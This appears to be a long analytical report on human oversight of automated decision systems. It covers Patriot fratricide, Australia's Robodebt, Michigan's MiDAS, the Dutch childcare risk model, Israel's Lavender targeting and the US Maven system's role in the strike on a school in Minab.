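Hawley found that the army still had not substantially lengthened its training and still moved people out of Patriot crews before they became truly proficient. It had mostly added new lessons to an old curriculum. When the army tested software upgrades, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when a test departed from its script.

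Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that Patriot and Aegis can both still select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. It argues that a weapon's designers largely determine, before any crew receives it, how well people can oversee it. The displays on the Vincennes and Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode support this, although the army could have changed training and staffing at any time.

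Crews still shoot down friendly aircraft. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, and Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, according to Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*. These losses alone do not show that automation was to blame. In December 2026, after an American aircraft brought down an F-16, the Pentagon announced it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting".

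## Automated welfare decisions in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands

A welfare agency can take weeks over a decision, whereas a Patriot missile crew may have a minute to question its computer, so the agency has time for a person to check each case. Yet in the 2010s, three governments relied on software to help accuse very large numbers of people of taking benefits they weren't entitled to. Officials in Australia and the US state of Michigan largely removed themselves from the decision. The Dutch tax office kept officials involved, but used a risk score to choose which families they would investigate.

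### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) ran a scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, investigated it. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a post on the law blog barnoldlaw, reproduces the Commission's overview of what happened.

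DHS had recipients' own reports of what they earned each fortnight, and the tax office had employers' reports of what they paid them, often as a single figure for the whole year. A mismatch could mean that the person had under-reported their income. DHS had compared these records for years, but only to decide which files to look at. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for exact figures.

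Under Robodebt, DHS asked the recipient to go online and explain the mismatch. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and recorded any difference as a debt.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight in a café from July to December, A$13,000 in total, and then loses the job. From January to June she claims a benefit and truthfully reports that she has no income. Her employer lists the period of work as the whole tax year, which has 26 fortnights. The software divides 13,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she was out of work.

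Under a hypothetical benefit that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, an income of A$500 would reduce the payment by A$200. Over 13 fortnights, the software would calculate that she was overpaid A$2,600, and a 10% penalty would bring the bill to A$2,860, even though she owes nothing.

The employer's total and the arithmetic were both right, but Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that help would arrive when they needed it. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. An expert who reported to the Commission explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, because the academic year and the tax year differ.

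DHS had evidence of this before the scheme began. In 2014, it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts its staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, but the comparison gave DHS good reason not to use averaging as proof of a debt.

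### Who removed the human check

Staff in DHS's compliance branch devised the scheme in 2014, when ministers were pressing the department for savings. They identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, compliance officers would have needed more than four decades to check them all. The predicted savings therefore depended on removing the officers from the process. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. By September 2016, DHS was sending 20,000 notices a week.

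The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was in charge of welfare policy, objected early on. Its lawyers advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and in January 2015 one of its officials strongly advised against the proposal. DHS responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief. In February, Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, approved further work based on a brief that still mentioned a need for new legislation. The version that went to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging. It said that no new legislation was needed and that there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

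The ministers on that committee formally controlled the scheme, since they could have refused to approve it. But most of them lacked the information they needed to object.

Two of the scheme's designers told the Commission they had thought averaging was lawful because DHS had always used it to calculate debts. The Commission found that DHS had used it fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. Morrison said officials had told him that averaging was an established practice, but the Commission rejected this as untrue. It found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, called her failure to correct the Cabinet document an oversight, but the Commission concluded that she had known the document was misleading and stayed silent.

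The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined the narrower question of whether six people had been corrupt, and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers as they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, had intentionally misled an investigation in 2017. It found that the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The anti-corruption commission referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence.

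### Making the citizen prove the machine wrong

Before Robodebt, DHS could not demand money until an officer had found evidence of an overpayment. Under the new scheme, a mismatch was enough unless the recipient disproved it, which recipients were often badly placed to do. DHS asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. DHS also left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to make people respond online.

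In effect, the recipient became the human on the loop, though many did not know there was a debt to stop. In pilots in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond to DHS, far more than its budget had assumed. Some had moved house or stopped checking an old account. The Commission called this result "alarming", according to extracts from its report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, because DHS could expect to raise debts by averaging in about 60% of cases. Officials drafted a briefing on the pilot for Campbell, but an email recorded Withnell saying it would not go to her. The Commission could not tell whether Campbell had preferred to hear the results orally or her staff had been afraid to give her bad news. By late January 2017, DHS had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

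DHS defended the scheme by saying that it used averaging only as a last resort. It also said that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and it denied critics' claims that the other 20% was an error rate. But DHS raised a debt when someone failed to reply, so the high share might show only that many people had not answered.

### Complaints, appeals and the end of the scheme

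Some DHS staff recognised the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her supervisors in 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. A whistle-blower said staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with either Taylor or the whistle-blower.

In 2017, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, restored a manual step that came before the system calculated a debt by averaging. The averaging itself remained, so an official could follow the procedure and still produce an unlawful debt. Tudge believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to continue. The Commission accepted this but thought he could still have investigated the problems and taken them to a more senior minister. It also found that he had abused his power by using information about individual recipients in the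 media to discourage criticism. By July 2017, he knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor.

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won because its members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. DHS then corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. It did not appeal against the rulings or properly refer them to DSS. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn about them.

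The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also examined the scheme in 2017. DSS first withheld its 2014 legal advice, then handed it over, falsely explaining that DHS had since changed the process. In April, the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited this finding for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The investigation therefore made the scheme harder to stop, because the officials under investigation controlled what the investigators knew.

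Two court cases ended the Australian scheme. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. The government stopped relying solely on averaging that November. In 2020, it agreed to repay A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel A$1.751 billion in debts.

Compensation took longer. In June 2026, a judge approved A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each, on top of an earlier A$112 million settlement. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the government had expected to save from the whole package. According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax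 free*, the payments were due before the end of 2026.

### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than DHS by letting software determine that people had committed fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost US$47 million. From October 2013 to August 2015, it searched unemployment claims for signs of fraud and issued findings without an employee reviewing them. The agency then demanded the money back, with penalties. One claimant, Theresa Martin, told Northern Express that she first learned of the accusation from a bill for almost $9,000. She was later cleared.

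Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* suggest that a serious fault in importing data meant MiDAS often made accusations without all the information it needed. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that a state lawyer told a court the agency had also used MiDAS to reassess claims from the previous six years.

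MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state first reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The error rate was lower in later batches. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had confirmed 52.5% of the cases it had reviewed so far that year.

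By August 2017, Michigan's unemployment agency had reviewed more than 62,000 fraud cases and reversed about 44,000, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). A union newspaper article, Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017), gives a reversal rate of 85%, which may cover only the cases that the computer decided alone.

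Michigan's final review covered people who had *not* appealed, and most of them had been wrongly accused of fraud. Those who did appeal had done somewhat better, possibly because people with strong cases were more likely to appeal. The state auditor found that only 8% of fraud findings survived an appeal, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). An agency can easily come to rely on appeals as its safeguard, assuming that anyone who doesn't appeal has accepted the decision. In Michigan, not appealing was very poor evidence of guilt, particularly as the auditor also found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which prevented people from appealing in time.

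An appeal also comes after the agency has made its accusation, and it covers only one case. A person who reviews decisions before they take effect could notice the same mistake in 50 files and prevent it in the next thousand. This works only if someone has the authority to halt the system as well as correct a single file.

Michigan changed its policy in 2015 to require employees to review and issue fraud findings, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In early 2017, the state reassigned the director of its Unemployment Insurance Agency and reached an agreement in a lawsuit over the automatic findings. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) describes plans to make its forms clearer and keep delaying collection during appeals. The agency later began refunding $20.8 million.

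### Risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office used software for a more limited task. From 2013 to July 2020, a model scored applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being inaccurate. The model was self-learning, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines as able to learn from experience and change how it works without a person programming each change. It served as a first filter, and officials then scrutinised the claims with the highest scores, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Because the model did not decide who had committed fraud, it was a decision-support system, like much of the software that armed forces use to suggest targets.

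The model used about 20 criteria. Amnesty's researchers found that one was Dutch citizenship and that applicants without it received higher scores, which they called racial profiling (DutchNews.nl, 2021). Another was income, and households with an income below €20,000 received 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores, according to DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud*.

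The tax office defended its use of income by citing "a statistical link between income size and the chance of a wrongful application", according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office singled out low income households for extra fraud checks* (2021). Such a link may well have existed, and it could justify checking a claim more carefully, but it was not evidence that a particular parent had cheated. An internal investigation in 2021 found that the model may have been illegitimate and discriminatory.

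Officials had some reason to trust risk models. In June 2019, the Netherlands Court of Audit praised the tax office's use of them on tax returns in *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models*. The models had doubled the share of selected returns that contained errors, from 17% to 34%, though about two-thirds of the selected returns were still correct. Selecting a correct return does little harm if an inspector checks it and then leaves the taxpayer alone, but it matters much more if officials treat a high score as a reason for suspicion.

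The Dutch tax office wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). One mother, Leysner, told the journalist Heikkila that she at first assumed her tax bill was "a big mistake". The affair took up nine years of her life and brought down the government in January 2021.

The model did not cause all of this harm. Officials still had to decide that an irregular claim was fraud and demand the money back, and some families may have come to their attention without a high score. Their review gave the office formal control over every decision, but they had effective control only if they could examine a claim without assuming that the score was right.

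### Why a fixed rule and a learned model fail differently

The Commission described Robodebt's software as "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. It applied the same rules until somebody changed them. Such a rule makes the same mistake whenever a case does not fit it, and a computer can repeat it hundreds of thousands of times. But people can read the rule. DSS's lawyers recognised the legal problem from a description of averaging before the scheme had produced any debts, and a recipient with old payslips could show exactly where the calculation had gone wrong. Robodebt lasted because people in charge ignored or hid what others already understood.

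A learned model may have no single faulty rule to find. It can improve average results while treating one group unfairly, and an official who sees only a high score may not know what produced it. Removing a sensitive criterion such as nationality may not end the unfair treatment, because another criterion, such as postcode, can act as a proxy. A self-learning model can also change after an auditor has approved it.

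The data may mislead the model too, if they reflect where officials looked in the past. Suppose two groups of families make exactly the same number of errors, but officials have been examining one group more often. The numbers here are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claims with an error | 500 | 500 |
| Share of claims that officials examine | 20% | 5% |
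| Errors that officials find | 100 | 25 |

A model that learns only from the errors found will rate group A as four times as risky. Officials who follow its scores will then examine group A even more often and find more errors there, which will seem to confirm the scores. The evidence does not establish how far this happened in the Netherlands, but any agency that trains a model on its own past investigations runs this risk.

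The Commission recommended that Australian agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. Publication would probably have exposed averaging quickly. For a learned model, an auditor would also need officials to check some claims at random, whatever their scores. Without such a sample, the auditor can't tell whether families with high scores make more mistakes than others.

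## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and the strike on a school in Minab

Armed forces now use software to suggest which people and buildings to attack. Like the Dutch tax office, which used a model to choose which families to investigate, they defend the practice by saying that a person makes the decision. The Israeli military says this about its strikes in Gaza, and American commanders say it about theirs in Iran. But Israeli officers have described approvals that took a few seconds, and American commanders approved a strike on a building in Minab that their database listed as military, although it had been a primary school for about a decade.

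### Lavender and the 20-second check

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet that was highly critical of the war in Gaza. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had used AI to find targets. They described a program called Lavender, which gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program learned from data on known members, then looked for people who resembled them. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number depended on the score threshold, which officers changed from time to time.

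About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, the army manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people, the kind of check an auditor of the Dutch model would have needed. The army found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time, and then let officers adopt the program's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on a name before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women.

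At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours to review. An error rate of 10% means that the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but that rate comes from a sample. If officers checked 300 names, sampling error would put the true number anywhere from roughly 2,400 to 5,000. The sources did not say how many of these people the air force bombed.

A Patriot crew may have only a minute to decide because a missile is on its way. Lavender's reviewers were under a different kind of pressure, since most of the people on the list were not attacking anyone at the time. The table shows how long a more careful review would have taken a hypothetical staff of 100.

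| Time spent on each name | Total for 37,000 names | Time for 100 officers working eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3,083 hours | About 4 days |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 hours | About 23 days |

Spending half an hour on each name would have taken about three weeks in a war that lasted two years. The sources said commanders kept pressing them for more targets, so the army's own demands largely caused the lack of time.

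More time would have helped only if the officers had used it to check more than a target's sex. The sources said Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people whose phone had once belonged to one. Many of them were men, so checking their sex would not have caught the error.

Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home. Hours could pass before the air force bombed the house, and officers did not always check that he was still there. According to the sources, some strikes killed a family after the man had left. They also said that in the early weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so misidentifying one man could lead to many deaths.

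The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted whether someone was one. It described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the requirements of international law and the military's own orders.

The denial that any such system exists is hard to reconcile with a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. A senior officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members based on a group of known ones, though he too stressed that people made the decisions. The statement about verification may accurately describe the rules, but the six officers were describing what people did under them. If an analyst's orders require an independent check but the commander accepts one that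 takes 20 seconds, the analyst has formal control but very little effective control.

The 20-second figure comes from one officer's testimony, and other reviewers may have been more careful. Outsiders cannot tell how typical that officer was without the army's records.

### How the Maven Smart System produces a strike

The American equivalent is better documented, because the Pentagon and its suppliers have shown it in public. The Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google worked on the project until 2018, when it withdrew after protests from its employees, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how the system gets from raw data to a strike:

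1. Maven gathers data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents. The version at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and now uses more.
2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts are supposed to confirm or reject these labels.
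3. The system puts the results on one map, together with the positions of friendly forces and civilian populations.
4. A user selects a target. An algorithm then proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could hit it, comparing distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result through drone or satellite feeds.

Maven also contains a large language model, which summarises documents, answers analysts' questions and can suggest courses of action. In the Iran war the model was Claude, made by Anthropic, which was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

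AI-assisted targeting clearly appeals to overworked staff. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff previously needed eight or nine systems to get from finding a target to attacking it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting team of about 20 people performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

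The models also make mistakes. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since then, but errors like these are why a person has to review the yellow boxes.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. CSIS puts the increase at tenfold, which implies an earlier pace of about one every 14 minutes. These averages don't measure the time spent on each target, since many teams worked at once and planners had picked many of the sites long before. But someone had to confirm that the files on all of the targets were still accurate.

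### A naval base that had become a school

One of those targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to a reconstruction by AP, the authorities fenced it off and turned it into a school over a decade ago. Its pupils included children of Guard officers and children from local families.

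The war began on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. AP reports that bombs started falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and that school staff began phoning parents to collect their children when they heard the news. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two younger relatives, who said their own father was coming. About ten minutes after leaving, he heard the explosions.

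Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports that two Tomahawks, a type of American cruise missile, hit the school. AP could not verify how many missiles struck the school itself, but its analysis of satellite images found that the attack hit at least five buildings in the compound.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest figure is the Minab prosecutor's final count, which Crust News breaks down as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars, a British group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It estimates the total at 157 to 168, according to AP. In the weeks after the strike, the American broadcaster NPR reported at least 165 deaths (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points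 to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*), while *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave at least 175.

The highest death toll, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from Cohen's CNN story *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, which cites Iranian state media. AP gives 168 as the state media's figure for the total dead, so the 14 adults may have been counted twice. The counts based on names are probably the most reliable, and they fall near the bottom of the range.

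### The note that never reached the target database

The building's new use was visible from above. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that builders had apparently finished separate walls and entrances by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image of people standing in front of the building on 1 December 2025, three months before the strike.

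An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, explains that this database dates from the 1980s, still relies heavily on manual entry, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years but never updated its entry, and the imagery they used for the strike was seven years old.

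Old entries on a target list become more dangerous as a war gets faster. Suppose a list of 1,000 military sites is correct when written, and each year 1% of those still in military use become civilian. The 1% is invented, and the true rate for Iran is unknown. After one year, about 10 entries are wrong, and after seven years, about 68 are. In a slow campaign, commanders might discover the problem after the first few strikes and order new checks. If they attack all 1,000 sites on the first day, they may hit most of the 68 before anyone notices the errors.

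Repeated reviews help little if each reviewer relies on the same old picture. Someone who looks at a seven-year-old image of a naval building will agree with the previous reviewer, just as two NORAD screens in 1979 matched because one computer fed both. A new satellite image, or the 2019 note, would have been independent evidence.

Cohen reports that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

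If those sources are right, the people at the top knew that much of the data was old and accepted the risk. The staff who prepared individual targets may have known less, or may have lacked the authority to slow the process. The United States had chosen the date of the attack, and the base had been there for years, so this target did not require a decision within minutes.

### Reviews before the approval

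A fixed site such as the Minab base normally goes through several checks before a strike, according to former military leaders interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The base would have been on a list that the United States had built up over decades, that CENTCOM maintained, and that military lawyers scrutinized. Reviewers would look at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for this comparison.

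Another check, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. American doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder says it is still unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out.

The military also had fewer people whose job was to protect civilians. Under a plan adopted in 2022, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, according to Lawfare. Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in 2025, cut these teams by roughly 90%, leaving fewer than 20 people. The team at CENTCOM shrank from ten people to one. According to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, none of these officials reviewed the Minab site.

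A cut like that leaves less time to check each target. If one person had spent a total of 24 hours before the war checking 1,000 targets, they would have had 86 seconds for each. Ten people, each working that long, would have had more than 14 minutes per target, which is probably enough to look up a recent satellite picture.

It is less certain whether they would have caught this error. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. But he said it was well known while he was there that the list was out of date. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented civilian deaths in Iran, but that it could have ensured a prompt inquiry.

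The Pentagon has not said who approved the strike on the school in Minab. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets and insisted that humans had approved the attack, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. No one has shown otherwise. The approving officer had the authority to refuse but apparently did not know that the target was a school.

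### From "human error" to over-reliance on AI

Donald Trump, the US president, at first said Iran had carried out the strike. But video showed a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and had traced the error to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). A US official and another person familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post (2026) a similar account.

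Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike on the school in Minab and pointed instead to "human error in wartime", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A week later, Albergotti's sources also blamed human error, by the people who gathered intelligence and studied satellite images. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. A web search or a scan of Iranian business listings could have found the school.

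Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) objected to any suggestion that human error excused the military. The group's Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the military had broken the laws of war and that this was more than "a blameless mistake". Lawfare argued in April that the fault lay with the institution, which had been building a programme to prevent this sort of error and then dismantled much of it.

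By July, some legal scholars thought it was too narrow to ask whether AI had misidentified the school. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepted that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argued that AI can amplify existing failures because it changes the conditions under which officers and lawyers exercise judgement.

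Two harsher accounts came out in September. On the 17th, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to update the targeting database "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, notes that the mission rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had accidentally hit the school. This is consistent with the American explanation, because the military could have aimed at the school building believing it was part of the base. The US State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible.

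A few days later, Bloomberg published its investigation, in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review pointed to outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and an over-reliance on AI. The pace of the campaign had left staff with much less time to finalise targets than in past wars, and Maven cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Some people at CENTCOM reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

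Headlines about the Pentagon "blaming AI" went further than this. The March and September explanations are compatible, because AI could have contributed in several ways:

| Possible role for AI | Evidence |
|---|---|
| It wrongly identified the school as a military building | None so far; the false label was in the database years before Maven's use in this war |
| It put the school on the target list | Disputed. The Arms Control Association describes an "AI-generated target list", while Albergotti's sources say people had probably listed the base long before |
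| It allowed commanders to attack more targets than staff could check | Supported by Bloomberg's sources and by the number of strikes |
| It led staff to assume that software had checked the data | Reported by Bloomberg's sources, but not confirmed by a published inquiry |

The last possibility is an unusual form of automation bias. The crews of Patriot batteries accepted the computer's output, whereas CENTCOM staff may have been reassured by the absence of a warning. That absence is only meaningful if the software checks for the problem. Palantir told Bloomberg that nothing showed its software to be at fault, and that the company was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If so, some users relied on Maven for a check that Palantir says the software was never meant to perform.

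### An investigation nobody can read

CENTCOM was still bombing Iran, so it had good reason to find out quickly what went wrong. Within a week of the strike, analysts had completed two stages of the standard damage review, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage, in which the DIA usually examines all the available intelligence, had not begun by early July because nobody had ordered it. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance. They also said CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders could have used it to avoid further mistakes.

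A US official gave CNN a different reason, saying that an independent inquiry replaced the DIA's review because the case clearly needed one. A general from outside CENTCOM led the inquiry and submitted his findings in April. CENTCOM then kept the findings for further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the organisation.

That may explain a delay of some weeks, but it is a weaker explanation for one of many months. One of CNN's sources said the Pentagon was "in damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. By contrast, AP notes that the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

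Members of Congress from both parties asked for the findings. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting of what happened". Trump told Fox News in July that he did not think a conclusive report was possible, and suggested that pictures of missile fragments might be "AI generated". In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released before the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months.

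No published version is known as of early December 2026. In mid-November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, were still considering how international law might hold the United States accountable. Without a published version, the claim that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike rests on what unnamed officials told one news organisation. It is plausible and specific, but outsiders cannot yet check how much weight the investigators gave it.

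### Is approval still control?

On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that a person's approval may not ensure control over decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI is doing more to identify and recommend targets while leaving people less time to intervene. Their concern extended beyond autonomous weapons. A decision-support system such as Maven can raise the same problem because it affects what the approving officer sees and how many decisions are waiting.

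The military's supporters reply that these tools improve judgement. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", since analysts still validate the labels and now have all the relevant data, including where civilians are, on one screen. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, is more cautious. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But his account also suggests that targeting skills were disappearing before the software arrived. He described targeting as a neglected career that had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

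Cukor's figures can be used to test the argument that faster targeting leaves room for judgement. If 100 people have 24 hours to prepare 100 targets, each target gets 24 person-hours of work, of which 3%, or about 43 minutes, is analysis. If software did all the data collection and commanders asked for 1,000 targets, each would get only 2.4 person-hours, but all of that could be analysis. The tool could therefore produce ten times as many targets with more than three times as much human analysis of each.

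The gain disappears if the organisation also cuts its staff. With 30 people, each target gets about 43 minutes again, and with ten it gets 14. The army's preferred statistic about Maven, that 20 people do the work of 2,000, measures the benefit in saved staff. On the first day in Iran, much of the benefit went into additional strikes. Commanders and ministers, not Maven's designers, decide whether any of it is left for checking targets.

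Better software might still have prevented this strike. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target automatically with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers have missed. Such a check could well have identified the school, which had a football pitch and a public business listing. But commanders might have bypassed this warning too, since CNN reported that they had already bypassed existing ones.

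## The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons and its dispute with Anthropic

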